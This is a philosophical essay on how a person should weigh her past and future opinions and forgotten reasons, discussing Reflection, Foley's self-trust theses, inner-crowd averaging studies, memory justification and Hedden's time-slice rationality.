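Huttegger argues for Reflection by appealing to accuracy. He first measures the inaccuracy of a credence as the square of its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the worrier will be 90% confident after a positive result, when there is a 46% chance that she is ill. Her expected inaccuracy is then 0.46 × 0.1² + 0.54 × 0.9², or about 0.44. If she were 46% confident, it would be 0.46 × 0.54² + 0.54 × 0.46², or about 0.25. She could make this improvement without learning anything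 more, by lowering her confidence to 46% whenever she found herself at 90%. In general, a person who learns only what her later credence is can expect to be most accurate by adopting her present credence conditional on that later credence. If she violates Reflection, the two differ, and she expects to be less accurate than she could be.

Huttegger extends the result from squared distance to a large family of measures on which a person always expects her own present credence to be more accurate than any other fixed number. This restriction seems fair, since otherwise she would expect to become more accurate by switching to another credence without learning anything.

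He is less convincing about memory. He counts forgetting as a kind of epistemic irrationality, though one that can be reasonable to tolerate when the alternative is too burdensome. But the traveler who reaches Shangri-La by the mountains remembers the road accurately, and she is right not to rely on that memory. Spohn's description of forgetting as *arational* fits her better, because she can foresee that she will know less without foreseeing that she will make a mistake.

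### What the restricted principle rules out

One could object that all these versions amount to saying that people should defer to their future opinions when it is right to do so. This is more or less true of Distorted Reflection. D equals r minus the credence the person should now have on the supposition that she will have credence r, so subtracting D from r just returns that credence. Briggs accepts that the rule follows from the probability axioms and compares it to Bayes's theorem, which is also useful because it breaks a difficult quantity into easier ones. But the rule does not determine how large D is, so a woman who thought that LSQ reveals a hidden human ability to fly could set D at 0 and still satisfy it.

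The objection is weaker against Qualified Reflection, which rules out a combination of attitudes that people do have. The small-town scientist is sure that her evidence over the next three months will be true and that she will respond to it properly. She thinks she will probably come to doubt her hypothesis, yet she sees no reason to doubt it today. She meets both of Briggs's conditions, so she has to defer to her future self. Briggs admits that some readers will find this hard to accept, because expecting evidence against a hypothesis is not the same as having it.

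But she already has some. Suppose she is 90% confident in the hypothesis and thinks there is a 60% chance that her confidence will rightly fall to 1%. Even if it would otherwise rise to 100%, her expected future credence is only 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 1, or about 41%. Her 90% confidence is coherent only if she puts the chance of such a fall at about 10% or less. So she must either think that her discovery is much more likely to hold up than those of most small-town scientists, or accept that their record already counts against it. She seems to have left that record out when she judged her evidence strong.

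The position may have a practical drawback. Briggs suggests that scientists may need confidence to succeed, and that a discipline may progress best if some of its members believe hypotheses on insufficient evidence. This is more a reason to work on a hypothesis than to believe it, and people can work hard on ideas they think will probably fail. But some can't, and if they all adjusted their credences as Qualified Reflection requires, they might abandon good hypotheses too early.

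The scientist could also avoid lowering her confidence by denying that she would respond properly. She might say that people in small towns lose heart because they work alone, so that if her credence fell to 1%, the evidence would support something like 30%. D would then be −0.29. This may be true, but a stubborn person would say the same, and because D depends on her own present credences, she can dismiss any future doubt in this way. Her best check is whether the hypotheses that her colleagues abandoned turned out to be false.

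The agnostic has a similar choice, and Briggs gives three ways of understanding her case. If she expects William James University to spoil her judgment, she needn't defer. If she expects it to make her sensitive to evidence she now misses, she should. If she expects some of each, she should defer in part. Briggs admits that, even on the second reading, the account can't accommodate an education that gave her good reason to question conditionalization itself.

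Elga suggests that a person deciding how far to defer to a self whose judgment she only partly trusts should set aside her own reasoning about the disputed question and the other self's answer to it, and ask which self she would expect to be right if they disagreed. The answer depends partly on how much the two agree on related questions. After an ordinary, gradual change of mind, they agree on most of them, so the later opinion should count for a lot. After a religious conversion or a philosophical idea that reorganizes much of what a person thinks, they agree on far fewer, and each self should heavily discount the other's opinion.

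This lets the agnostic discount the theist she may become. But a woman about to get an excellent education could discount her later opinions in the same way, because learning a great deal would also change her views on many related questions. Elga accepts that in such cases the earlier and later selves may inevitably distrust each other.

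## Foley's case for trusting both past and future opinions

Foley's argument starts from the claim that a person who asks whether to trust her earlier or later self has no proof that her present judgment is reliable either, though she usually takes it for granted. He turns to past and future opinions near the end of *Intellectual trust in oneself and others*, after discussing trust in one's current opinions and in other people's.

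### From present opinions to past and future ones

Descartes tried to give such a proof. He argued from things he perceived "clearly and distinctly" that a good God exists, and then relied on God's goodness to show that whatever he perceived in this way was true. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, agrees with Foley that every proof of this kind is circular. To follow an argument, a person has to see that each step is valid and remember the earlier steps when she reaches the later ones, so an argument that these abilities are reliable already relies on them. Foley takes the same view of perception, introspection and longer-term memory, and Fricker agrees.

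Foley concludes that all inquiry begins with a leap of faith. According to Gelfert's review in *Logical Analysis and History of Philosophy*, Foley expects people to limit that faith through self-criticism. In Foley's view, a belief is rational if it would survive the believer's own most severe scrutiny, but it can still be false. A brain in a vat, fed false experiences by a machine, could have beliefs that pass this test and are nearly all wrong. Fricker spells out a step she finds only implicit in Foley, which explains why people may use their faculties before examining them. Nobody can form beliefs without using their faculties, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so using them is at least permissible.

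The man with the diary has held many of his present opinions for years, and his old views about whom to trust and what is worth checking have influenced the newer ones. He also has the same eyes, memory and habits of reasoning that he had five years ago, and lives in much the same surroundings. If he decided that his opinions back then were generally worthless, he would have to explain why the opinions he has since built on them, using the same abilities, are any better. If he can't, he is being inconsistent in trusting only the later ones.

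The argument for trusting future opinions is similar. A person's present opinions will influence the ones he holds in five years, and he will form those with the same abilities. So if he expects his future opinions to be generally worthless, he needs to explain why his abilities serve him well now but will fail him then. Foley sums this up by saying that self-trust "radiates outward."

Foley argues for trusting other people in the same way, because most of them have faculties like one's own and grew up in broadly similar surroundings. Gelfert doubts that surroundings are similar enough in societies as diverse as modern Western ones. This is less of a problem within one life, since people usually have more in common with themselves five years ago than with a stranger. But someone who has left a cult in the meantime may have very little in common with their earlier self.

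### The three theses and the diary

Foley sums up his position in three theses, which Gelfert sets out. The *credibility thesis*, which concludes the argument so far, is that a person who generally trusts her current opinions should also generally trust her past ones. The fact that she once believed something therefore gives her a prima facie reason to believe it now, meaning a reason that counts unless something defeats it. According to the *priority thesis*, a conflicting current opinion defeats that reason. According to the *special reason thesis*, she should still defer to the old opinion if she has reasons to think that her past self was "in a better position to evaluate" the question than she is now.

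These theses answer the diary problem. Suppose the man wrote that his grandfather worked in Lisbon before the war. He has no opinion about this now, so the entry gives him a reason to believe it, even though he can't remember who told him. He also wrote that faulty wiring caused the fire at a neighbor's shop, but he now thinks it was arson. His current opinion takes priority. In a third entry, he wrote that a certain bridge was closed for repairs that week, though he now seems to remember driving across it then. People usually know better what is closed this week than what was closed five years ago, so he has a special reason to trust the diary.

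The old opinions therefore matter mostly when the man no longer has a view. This seems reasonable for the fire if he remembers why he blamed the wiring and has since learned that those reasons were bad, but less so if he has forgotten them. Suppose he is only 55% confident that it was arson, and thinks he was twice as likely to write "faulty wiring" if the wiring was to blame as if it was arson. The entry should then change his odds on wiring from 45:55 to 90:55, a credence of about 62%, so he would be wrong to ignore it just because he already leans toward arson.

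Foley might reply that the man's present opinion already reflects what he knew five years ago, so giving weight to his old opinion would count the same evidence twice. This is sometimes true, since a person can retain the effect of evidence after forgetting the evidence itself. But the man was surprised to find the entry, which suggests that the old evidence no longer influences his opinion much.

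### Foreseen opinions

Foley treats future opinions in the same way. If a person knows she will believe something in a year, she has a prima facie reason to believe it now. If that future opinion conflicts with her present one, the present one takes priority unless she has special reasons to think her later self will be better placed to judge. Ulysses has no such reason, because he knows the Sirens' songs will distort his thinking. A patient who learns that tomorrow's laboratory results will convince her she is ill does have such a reason, because by then she will have evidence she lacks today.

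Van Fraassen's Reflection principle gives the same answer in the patient's case, but he and Foley disagree about what needs to be justified. Van Fraassen thinks a person has to defer to her future opinion, so he has to explain why Ulysses is not a real exception. Foley lets her keep her present opinion until she has a reason to give it up.

Suppose a woman trusts her brother, and an infallible oracle tells her only that in a year she will believe he has been lying to her. According to the priority thesis, she should go on trusting him unless she has special reasons to think she will be a better judge in a year. But she will probably know more about him by then, because people usually learn things over time. If that is a special reason, there is one for most future opinions, and the later opinion should normally prevail. If it isn't, the priority thesis seems too strict. Past opinions don't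 raise this difficulty, because an earlier self has usually seen less. Foley's theses treat past and future opinions alike, but learning over time usually favors the later opinion in both cases.

A person can remember her past opinions or find them in an old diary, but because oracles are rare, she usually has to predict her future ones. Foley devotes a section of the chapter to the reasons she could have for such a prediction. Often they are her reasons for the opinion itself. A juror may expect to think the defendant guilty when the trial ends, because the prosecution's evidence is strong and she doubts that the defense has an answer. If she then became more confident of his guilt because she expects to believe in it, she would be counting the prosecution's evidence twice.

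In other cases she can predict the opinion because she knows of a cause unrelated to its truth, such as ten drinks or the Sirens. Then she also knows why she should disregard it. And when she hears that a laboratory result will change her mind, she learns something about the result. So by the time she can predict a future opinion, she usually knows enough about its source to judge it on that basis, and the fact that she will hold it rarely gives her much more reason to believe it.

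A person can't finish thinking about a question by predicting what she will conclude. If she is halfway through a proof and expects to conclude that the theorem is true, her expectation depends on how she thinks the other half will go, and she still has to check that half.

### From opinions in general to one old opinion

Vorobej (2006), in *Defeasibility, Trust, and the Priority Thesis*, points out that on Foley's view a person could trust herself and distrust other people without contradicting herself, but that the facts about human beings make this "extremely difficult". The same presumably goes for her own past opinions. If a surgeon had replaced all of a man's opinions last night, he could trust the new ones without trusting the old. Other people can't consistently distrust their past opinions because, as a contingent fact, they reached their present opinions by way of them.

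Fricker doesn't think consistency does much to justify trusting other people, even in the ordinary case. In her view, a person learns through her own faculties that many people around her are reliable about various subjects, and this is enough to justify trusting them. How their reliability compares with her own mostly doesn't matter. Fricker thinks a person with no firm view on a question should accept what someone says about it if she has evidence that he is an expert on it, and that a person with a firm view should give it up only if she has evidence that he is more of an expert than she is.

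Fricker's rules for people with and without firm views resemble Foley's theses, but she asks for evidence where he relies on a presumption. This difference matters for the diary. We may rely on our faculties without proof because we have no alternative. The man also has no real alternative to relying on his past opinions as a whole, since so many of his present ones depend on them. But he could easily do without the entry about Lisbon. His only reason to believe it is that entries like it tend to be true, and how often they are true is an empirical question.

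Even a good general record isn't enough to justify trusting opinions he has abandoned. Suppose the diary contains 1,000 claims he believed, 800 of them true, and that he now has an opinion on all of them and is right about 840. Over the five years he has corrected 40 more mistakes than he has added. How much he should trust an abandoned opinion then depends on how often he has changed his mind.

| Entries on which he changed his mind | Mistakes he corrected | Mistakes he introduced | Share of abandoned opinions that were true |
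|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| 60 | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 40% |

In each row his past self was right 80% of the time overall, but right about at most 40% of the opinions he has since given up. He therefore can't infer much about an entry he now rejects from his general trust in the past. The table doesn't quite support the priority thesis either. In the last row his present opinion is more likely to be true, but the old one has a 40% chance of being true, which is too high to ignore. If he had become no more reliable over the five years, exactly half of the abandoned opinions would be true, and he would have no reason to favor his present ones.

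The man can only estimate these numbers, using diary entries about matters that have since been settled, such as who would win an election or whether a friend's business would survive. Where he changed his mind before the answer came out, he can count how often the change was for the better.

### Averaging one's own guesses

Psychologists have tested more directly whether an earlier opinion contains anything that a later one lacks. In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked 428 people eight questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked, without warning, for a second, different guess, from half of the participants immediately and from the other half three weeks later. On the whole, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Compared with the first guess, averaging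 reduced the squared error by about 6.5% when the second guess was immediate and by about 16% when it came three weeks later.

Another person's guess would have helped more than a second guess of one's own. Vul and Pashler calculated that two immediate guesses from one person were worth about as much as 1.11 guesses from different people, and that two guesses three weeks apart were worth about 1.32. If averaging across people halves the part of the error they don't share, these figures imply that asking one other person would have reduced the squared error by about a third, roughly twice as much as waiting three weeks and asking oneself.

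Averaging a person's guesses helps when her errors change between guesses. If the true figure is 32% and she guesses 50% and then 20%, she is off by 18 points and then by 12, but her average of 35% is off by only 3. If she guesses 50% and then 40%, her average is off by 13 points, which is no better on average than picking one guess at random. A person who thinks that most airports are in rich countries will probably think so both times, and averaging her own guesses won't remove the resulting error. Averaging with someone else's guess might, since that person may not share the belief.

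In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan. They again found that averaging helped, whether people made the second guess immediately or three weeks later.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The wisdom of many in one mind*, tested whether people could gain from averaging two of their own estimates without waiting between them. About a hundred people estimated the dates of historical events. Some then estimated each date again, and gained almost nothing from averaging. The others had to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why it might be, and use those reasons to make a new one. Averaging their two estimates gave them roughly half the gain they would have had from averaging with another person.

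Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The wisdom of the inner crowd in three large natural experiments*, analyzed about 1.2 million guesses from competitions in which visitors to a Dutch casino chain estimated how many objects were in a large transparent container. The prize was 100,000 euros, and many visitors entered more than once. Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, especially when more time had passed between them. But averaging even a large number of guesses from one person was barely more accurate than averaging two guesses from different people.

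These results support the credibility thesis. A guess that someone made three weeks ago carries some information that her present guess lacks, though she has probably forgotten how she arrived at it. The results are harder to reconcile with the priority thesis, since the two guesses conflict and she still does better by using both. The special reason thesis doesn't help, because three weeks ago she was in about the same position to judge and made somewhat different mistakes. Foley could say that a guess about airports is hardly an opinion, and that priority belongs to views a person has thought through. But then the priority thesis wouldn't apply to the man who is 55% sure of arson either, and many of people's opinions are closer to his than to a considered view.

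The experiments are less informative about opinions that a person has abandoned for a reason. As far as anyone knows, the participants learned nothing relevant between their guesses, so neither guess was better supported than the other. The patient who first thought a positive result made her 92% likely to be ill, and later worked out that the answer was 46%, shouldn't average the two to get 69%, because she knows what was wrong with the first figure. The man who can't remember why he stopped blaming the wiring is closer to the participants, although he may have had a good reason that he has since forgotten.

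## Whether a belief stays reasonable after its reasons are forgotten

The man with the diary had forgotten his old opinions as well as his reasons for them. More often, people keep an opinion and forget only the reasons. In *Internalism Exposed* (1999), the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes Sally, who read in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for one's health and reasonably believed it. A year later she still believes it, but she no longer remembers where she learned it and has come across nothing since that supports or undermines it.

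Most people think Sally's belief is still reasonable, though it is hard to say why. She can't appeal to an article she has forgotten, and she may know nothing else that bears on the question. In *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, McGrath (2007) uses an example to show how common her situation is. He is sure that there were three Punic Wars, and less sure that it will rain later in the week, although he has just looked at the forecast. Yet he can give better evidence for the rain. He knows a rough story about Rome and Carthage, but nothing in it shows that there were exactly three wars. If beliefs were reasonable only when people could still give good grounds for them, most of what people believe about history would be unreasonable.

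### Keeping reasons without recalling them

Preservationists say that Sally doesn't need any new evidence, because her belief is still as reasonable as it was when she formed it.

Tyler Burge, the best-known defender of this view, first argued for it by considering long proofs. Suppose a mathematician proves a minor result on Monday and uses it to prove a theorem on Thursday, when she can no longer recall how Monday's proof went. If her only reason for accepting the minor result on Thursday were that she seems to remember proving it, her theorem about numbers would rest partly on a claim about her own psychology. The same would be true of a proof completed in a single afternoon, since she relies on memory for its earlier steps too. Burge thinks memory keeps the earlier steps available, along with whatever made them reasonable, without itself becoming a premise.

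Burge (1997), in *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory*, applies this to retained beliefs in general. He calls memory *preservative* when it merely keeps a belief available, and substantive when it contributes something of its own, as when the mathematician remembers the afternoon she found the proof. Sally's memory of the broccoli claim is preservative, and Burge does not require her to be able to defend the claim. According to a review of his essay collection *Cognition through Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he distinguishes justification, which a person has when she can cite good reasons, from entitlement, which she can have without being able to cite any.

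The proof example supports less than Burge needs. It shows that it must still be reasonable for the mathematician to believe Monday's result on Thursday, but not that her reasons must be the ones she had on Monday. McGrath points out that if someone questioned the result, she might well answer that she proved it last week, which is a reason about herself.

The word "preservationism" also covers two claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* separates. The first is that a reasonable belief stays reasonable while a person keeps it in memory. The second is that memory can do no more than this, so a belief adopted without good reason does not become reasonable just because the person has kept it for years. Frise (2016), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, calls the first claim an unchallenged orthodoxy and then argues against it.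 Philosophers disagree more about beliefs adopted without good reason.

In *Change in View*, Gilbert Harman (1986) adds a practical argument for discarding one's reasons. People have limited memory and time. Someone who stored the grounds for each of her beliefs, so that she could revise the belief if any of them failed, would fill her mind with details she almost never needed. Harman thinks she should normally keep the conclusion and discard the grounds. She should give up a belief if she comes to think she reached it for bad reasons, but not merely because she can't recall the reasons.

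A person who follows this advice will miss some corrections. In one of McGrath's examples, a family friend tells a child that Florence Nightingale pushed for medical reforms during the Crimean War. As an adult, she finds out that the friend was unreliable, but by then she has forgotten that he was the source. McGrath thinks it is reasonable for her to keep the belief, and her only alternative seems to be doubting everything she learned in childhood.

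Harman's argument explains why people shouldn't try to keep all their reasons. It gives little guidance on how confident they should be in the beliefs that remain, since discarding reasons saves just as much effort when the conclusion is false.

### Three other answers

In *The Epistemological Disunity of Memory*, Teroni says the most intuitive answer is that Sally has evidence now, because she seems to remember that broccoli is healthy. On this view her impression, rather like a visual experience, supports what she seems to remember unless she has reason to doubt it. A Harvard (2025) lecture handout lists other things she could appeal to, including how confident she feels, any supporting evidence she can easily retrieve, and her belief that her memory is generally reliable.

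The trouble is that Sally believes broccoli is healthy even while she is filling in a tax form and has no impression of remembering anything about vegetables. Defenders of the view can reply that she *would* have the impression if she thought about the question. But McGrath reports an example from Goldman in which being disposed to have the impression isn't enough. A man who can't recall his childhood telephone number might recognize it if he heard it. Until he hears it, he has no evidence about the number, even though he is disposed to get some. McGrath also describes looking at a photograph of one of his identical twin sons and remarking that it's a great picture of Thomas. He can't tell the twins apart in pictures, but there are mountains in the background, and Thomas was the one he took to the mountains. He relies on his memory of the trip without attending to it or having any impression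 of remembering it.

McGrath's own answer is conservatism, the view that it is reasonable for a person to keep believing something unless she has a special reason to stop. On this view, Sally doesn't need any evidence, past or present, because holding the belief is enough.

This sounds much too generous, because a gambler who decides that red is due after five blacks in a row would apparently be entitled to his conclusion just by reaching it. McGrath replies that the gambler still remembers his reasoning and could see what is wrong with it by ordinary thinking. A belief loses its protection if the believer already has in mind what she needs to form an objection and could form it without brilliance. The last condition is there for people like the logician Gottlob Frege, whose Axiom V led to a contradiction that nobody noticed until Bertrand Russell did. McGrath thinks Frege was reasonable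 to believe the axiom until then.

Conservatism also seems to count some reasons twice. Suppose a friend explains that birds can find plenty of worms and bugs in summer, so they won't bother much with a birdfeeder. If she then adds that she is convinced by this, her listener learns nothing more about birds. Similarly, a person who still has her evidence shouldn't become more confident because she notices that she already believes the conclusion. McGrath suggests that merely having a belief may count in its favor only when the person lacks information about her past evidence. His conservatism then applies mainly to long-held beliefs.

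David Christensen objects that conservatism favors a person's beliefs because they are hers, when it should make no difference whose they are. McGrath answers that her beliefs deserve trust because they are beliefs, and that people may presume any belief to be well formed and well maintained until they learn otherwise. This answer avoids the charge of favoritism, but it makes conservatism depend on a presumption that would be hard to defend if most beliefs were badly formed.

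The remaining answer treats memory as testimony from a former self. On this view, Sally is in much the same position as the man reading his diary. She should trust the broccoli claim she finds in her memory as far as she has reason to think that her memory is accurate and that she used to be a good judge of such claims. Barnett (2015), in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, calls this the diary model and argues against it.

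In Barnett's main example, a detective concludes from his clues that Professor Plum committed a murder. He later tells the chief of police, without thinking about the clues. The chief's reason for believing this is the detective's word. The detective's reason is still the clues, which he still knows even though he isn't thinking about them. On the diary model, he would believe it because he seems to remember it, so his reasons would change each time he stopped thinking about the clues. Years later, when he has forgotten the case and finds Plum's name in an old diary, he is in the same position as the chief.

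Barnett restricts his argument to cases where the person has forgotten nothing. He leaves forgotten evidence open as a harder problem, and thinks the diary model may help with it. Still, his argument suggests that the clues can be the detective's reasons as long as they are somewhere in his memory. If he forgets them and remembers only that Plum did it, they can no longer be his reasons in the same way, and his belief is much more like a diary entry stored in his head.

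### Testing the answers

On all four answers, Sally may keep her belief, but the answers differ on three harder cases. In the first, a man believes that his father forgave his uncle before he died. He originally believed it only because he wanted it to be true, but he has forgotten this and assumes that someone told him. In the second, a woman once read a decisive refutation of something she believes, and has since forgotten the refutation. In the third, two people have minds that are now exactly alike but have different pasts. In the table, "preservationism" means both of the claims that go by that name.

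| View | Wishful origin forgotten | Refutation forgotten | Same mind, different pasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservationism | Still unreasonable | Still unreasonable | One may be reasonable and the other not |
| Conservatism | Reasonable to keep | Reasonable to keep, if she never stopped believing it | Both reasonable to keep, perhaps after a first moment |
| Seeming to remember | Reasonable | Reasonable | Equally reasonable |
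| Memory as testimony | Depends on how reliable he has reason to think he was | Depends on how reliable she has reason to think she was | Equally reasonable |

#### Wishful thinking

In *The Problem of Memory Knowledge* (1999), Huemer denies both that a memory experience provides a new justification and that memory merely preserves the old one. As McGrath describes his view, a memory belief is justified only if the person both formed it properly and kept it properly. The son's belief fails this test. Many philosophers agree that forgetting a belief's bad origin can't improve the belief, which Alexander Jackson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, summarizes as "garbage in, garbage out". Goldman similarly objects to relying on the vividness of Sally's recollection, since she could recall the broccoli claim just as vividly if she had picked it up from a disreputable source.

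McGrath discusses a man who falsely believes that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War because his six-year-old son told him so. The man has forgotten the source. If preservationism is right, he should drop this belief and keep his belief that there were three Punic Wars, although as far as he can tell they are equally reasonable. He could only get this right by luck.

Barnett imagines a listener who hears one claim from Sherlock and another from Clouseau, and has no evidence that either man is more reliable. Sherlock has good reasons for his claim and Clouseau doesn't, but it would still be irrational for the listener to believe only Sherlock. Barnett thinks memory differs from testimony when a person still has her original reasons, because she can then see which of her beliefs rest on bad ones. Once she has forgotten the reasons for all of them, she can no longer do this, and she seems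 to be in the same position as the listener.

McGrath's later chapter, *The justification of memory beliefs*, distinguishes historical justification from justification to retain a belief. The son's belief can be historically unjustified even though it is reasonable for him to keep it. This distinction settles much of the disagreement, since preservationists are mostly right about the belief's history and their opponents are mostly right about what he should do now.

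Suppose a person has forgotten where some of his beliefs came from. 70% of them came from good sources, and 95% of those are true, while only half of the others are. If nothing else distinguishes these beliefs, his credence in any one of them should be 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 82%. So he should become less confident in a belief that deserved 95% when he knew its source, and more confident in one that deserved 50%. Thomas Senor, a preservationist, argues that forgetting should affect good and bad beliefs in the same way. He thinks that since a belief doesn't become less reasonable when a person forgets the evidence for it, it shouldn't become more reasonable when she forgets the evidence against it. The calculation also treats both kinds of belief alike, but it moves them toward the average.

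For Sally, 82% is low enough to allow for the chance that she got the claim from a tabloid, and high enough to explain why people consider her belief reasonable. She may be able to do better than the average if she tends to feel surer about things she learned from good sources, because her feeling of confidence then gives her some information about the forgotten evidence. McGrath's confidence about the Punic Wars may be an example, because he has probably come across the number three many times.

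#### A forgotten refutation

Forgetting that a belief is wrong seems worse than forgetting why one believed it. Conservatism and the appeal to seeming memories both imply that the woman can become reasonable again just by forgetting what she read. McGrath considers an extreme version, in which a man with a convenient belief about tax policy hears that an economist's paper might well change his mind. He avoids the paper and then takes a pill to forget the whole episode.

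McGrath thinks that on most theories, including his own, the man may again be reasonable in his belief once the pill has worked, though he has lost the chance to find out whether he is right. This seems right about him at the later time, provided we can still criticize him for taking the pill, which was wrong even though he doesn't know about it now.

Most people forget refutations without trying to. If the woman did, conservatism protects her belief only if she never gave it up. If she stopped believing the claim when she read the refutation, and it came back to her a year later as something she had always known, then it is a new belief, based on an impression of remembering. She doesn't know this, so she will treat it like her other beliefs. On the testimony view, she ought to allow for the possibility that she once rejected the claim, just as someone reading an old diary should remember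 that its author may have changed his mind without crossing anything out.

Richard Feldman, Earl Conee and Jennifer Lackey argue that a person who knows she is generally careful about what she believes has support for a belief whose origin she doesn't know, even if she has forgotten a good objection to it. That support is only as good as her estimate of how careful she is.

#### Two pasts, one present mind

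Suppose a demon creates Vic, an exact duplicate of a man called Ric, with the same apparent memories. Vic has never learned anything, so memory has nothing to preserve for him. Most people would still find it odd to call Ric's beliefs reasonable and Vic's unreasonable, as defenders of the time-slice view would expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Matthew Frise also uses the case against conservatism. If Vic's beliefs are reasonable only because he already held them, they become reasonable a moment after his creation, though nothing in his mind has changed. Conservatives could answer that Vic can reasonably keep his beliefs from the start because he has them from the start, but then his present belief counts, not its history.

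Thomas Kelly's example, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia, supports the opposite conclusion. Two people work through a long piece of reasoning, and one of them makes a serious mistake, but by the end their minds are exactly alike. They might be engineers who have both concluded that a bridge can carry 40 tons, and who remember only the figure and having worked it out carefully. The engineer who didn't make the mistake still seems better justified.

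But if both engineers have to decide now whether to let a 35-ton truck across, it's hard to think of advice that would apply to only one of them. Neither can follow "Rely on your figure if you made no mistake" without redoing the calculation. The difference between them doesn't seem to affect how much either should now trust their figure, though it does matter for whether they know the answer and how well each did the work.

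### How well people know their own reasons

On the testimony view, a person should trust a remembered conclusion to the extent that she has reason to think she formed it well and kept it intact. Conservatives say she may presume that she did. Psychologists have examined, in two sets of experiments, whether people hold their own reasons to a high standard and whether they notice when their beliefs change.

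Trouche and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, asked people to solve a series of reasoning problems and write an argument for each answer. The participants then evaluated arguments that other people had supposedly given about the same problems, but one of these arguments was their own. Among those who didn't notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had written shortly before.

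Someone who remembers a conclusion but not the argument for it often assumes the argument must have been good, because she wouldn't have accepted it otherwise. These results weaken that assumption, since people apparently accept arguments from themselves that they would reject from a stranger. In the calculation above, if only 50% rather than 70% of the beliefs whose origins the man has forgotten came from good sources, his credence in each should fall from 82% to about 73%.

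The percentages leave out everyone who spotted the trick, and those people may have been more attached to their arguments or remembered them better. The problems were also logical puzzles, on which people often make mistakes, rather than questions the participants had thought about for years. Participants who took their own argument for someone else's were more likely to reject it when it supported a wrong answer than when it supported a right one, so many of them were correcting a mistake, not simply being hostile to other people's arguments.

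Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor Metacognitive Awareness of Belief Change*, studied whether people know what they used to think. They asked participants how effective they thought spanking was for disciplining children. In a later session, participants read a one-sided text that either agreed or disagreed with their view, then reported their current belief and tried to recall their original answer. Those who read a text they disagreed with were more likely to change their minds, and participants tended to remember their original beliefs as closer to their current ones than they had been.

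A person in this position can't fully tell that she has changed her mind. If she believes that she has always disapproved of spanking, she may count that as a point in the belief's favor, when she actually acquired it from an article she read that afternoon. This is a problem for conservatism, which tells her to keep her present belief but gives her no way to take account of the earlier one, which may have rested on more evidence than one article. Such misremembering also makes Spohn's and Foley's advice to defer to a better-placed past self less useful, because people who rely on memory to find out what that self believed will often recall something close to what they believe now.

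Wolfe and Williams tested opinions on only one topic, how to bring up children, and these may be easier to shift and harder to recall than a belief about the number of Punic Wars. Their result also concerns memory of having held a belief, which is different from memory of facts. Sally may have no idea when she started to believe that broccoli is healthy and still be right that it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, psychologists now think people partly construct their memories of events instead of retrieving a stored record, but there is little evidence that this generally makes the memories less accurate.

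A person who becomes less sure of her old conclusions doesn't have to abandon them. McGrath imagines being at a party with a professional ichthyologist while holding the amateur belief that scrod is a species of fish. The belief is false, but he has no particular reason to doubt it, so it's reasonable for him both to keep believing it and to ask her about it. Sally can likewise go on believing that broccoli is healthy and still look it up before she advises a friend who is ill. If she had written down her reasons, she could also check them herself, and Trouche's experiments suggest that she would do this better if she read them as though someone else had written them.

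## Whether beliefs held at different times must fit together

The two engineers who remember the same figure for the bridge should give the same answer about the truck, even though only one of them calculated correctly. This suggests that a person's past affects what she should believe now only through what it has left in her mind. Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) defends this as a general claim called Synchronicity, that what a person ought to believe at one time does not depend directly on what she believes at any other time. It adds a second claim, Impartiality, that her beliefs about her own past and future opinions matter in the same way as her beliefs about other people's.

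Together these claims make up the time-slice view, where a time-slice is a person at a single moment. The view conflicts with conditionalization, which requires a person's new credences to depend on her old ones, and with Reflection, which requires her to defer to her future self but not to her neighbor.

### Teleporters and internalism

Hedden imagines a woman called Pre who steps into a machine in New York. It scans her body, destroys it, and builds two exact copies, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre survives as Lefty, as Righty, as both or as neither. Suppose Lefty learns something new. If she is Pre, conditionalization requires her to update Pre's old credences on what she has learned. If she isn't, she has only just come into existence, and the rule doesn't require her to use Pre's credences. So she would have to solve a problem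 in metaphysics before she could decide, say, how likely it is to rain. Hedden thinks this is absurd, because Lefty needs to consider only the evidence she has now, including what she seems to remember.

A defender of conditionalization could appeal to psychological continuity instead of personal identity. Lefty is psychologically continuous with Pre whether or not they are the same person. Hedden answers that continuity comes in degrees, and nobody has a formula for being partly bound by an earlier person's credences. He also asks why continuity should bind anyone at all, since Lefty's continuity with Pre is usually not evidence about the weather. The second objection is more serious, because someone might find a formula that answers the first.

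Hedden's other argument starts from internalism, the view that being rational means responding sensibly to one's own perspective. If a machine feeds a person false experiences, she can still be reasonable in believing them. Hedden thinks internalists should treat memory the same way, because a person's perspective consists of her present mental state, and her past matters only through its effect on that state.

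Synchronicity is a weak form of internalism. It doesn't require a person to be able to tell what mental states she is in, and it is even compatible with the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that knowledge is a mental state. Someone who thinks that truly remembering is a different mental state from seeming to remember can therefore accept Synchronicity and still say that two people with the same apparent memories should believe different things. Hedden allows that Burge's account of memory might fit his view in this way. So we can't use Synchronicity to decide the case of the engineers until we know what counts as a mental state.

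### A rule for each moment

To replace conditionalization, Hedden relies on a further claim, Uniqueness, which says that any total body of evidence makes exactly one set of credences rational. He then imagines the credences that it would be rational to have before getting any evidence, and calls them the rational prior, P. A person whose total evidence is now E should have this credence in any claim H:

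P(H | E)

This rule doesn't use her earlier credences. But if her evidence grows from E₁ to E₁ and E₂, her credence in H should go from P(H | E₁) to P(H | E₁ and E₂), as conditionalization requires. If she forgets E₂, under the rule her credence should return to P(H | E₁).

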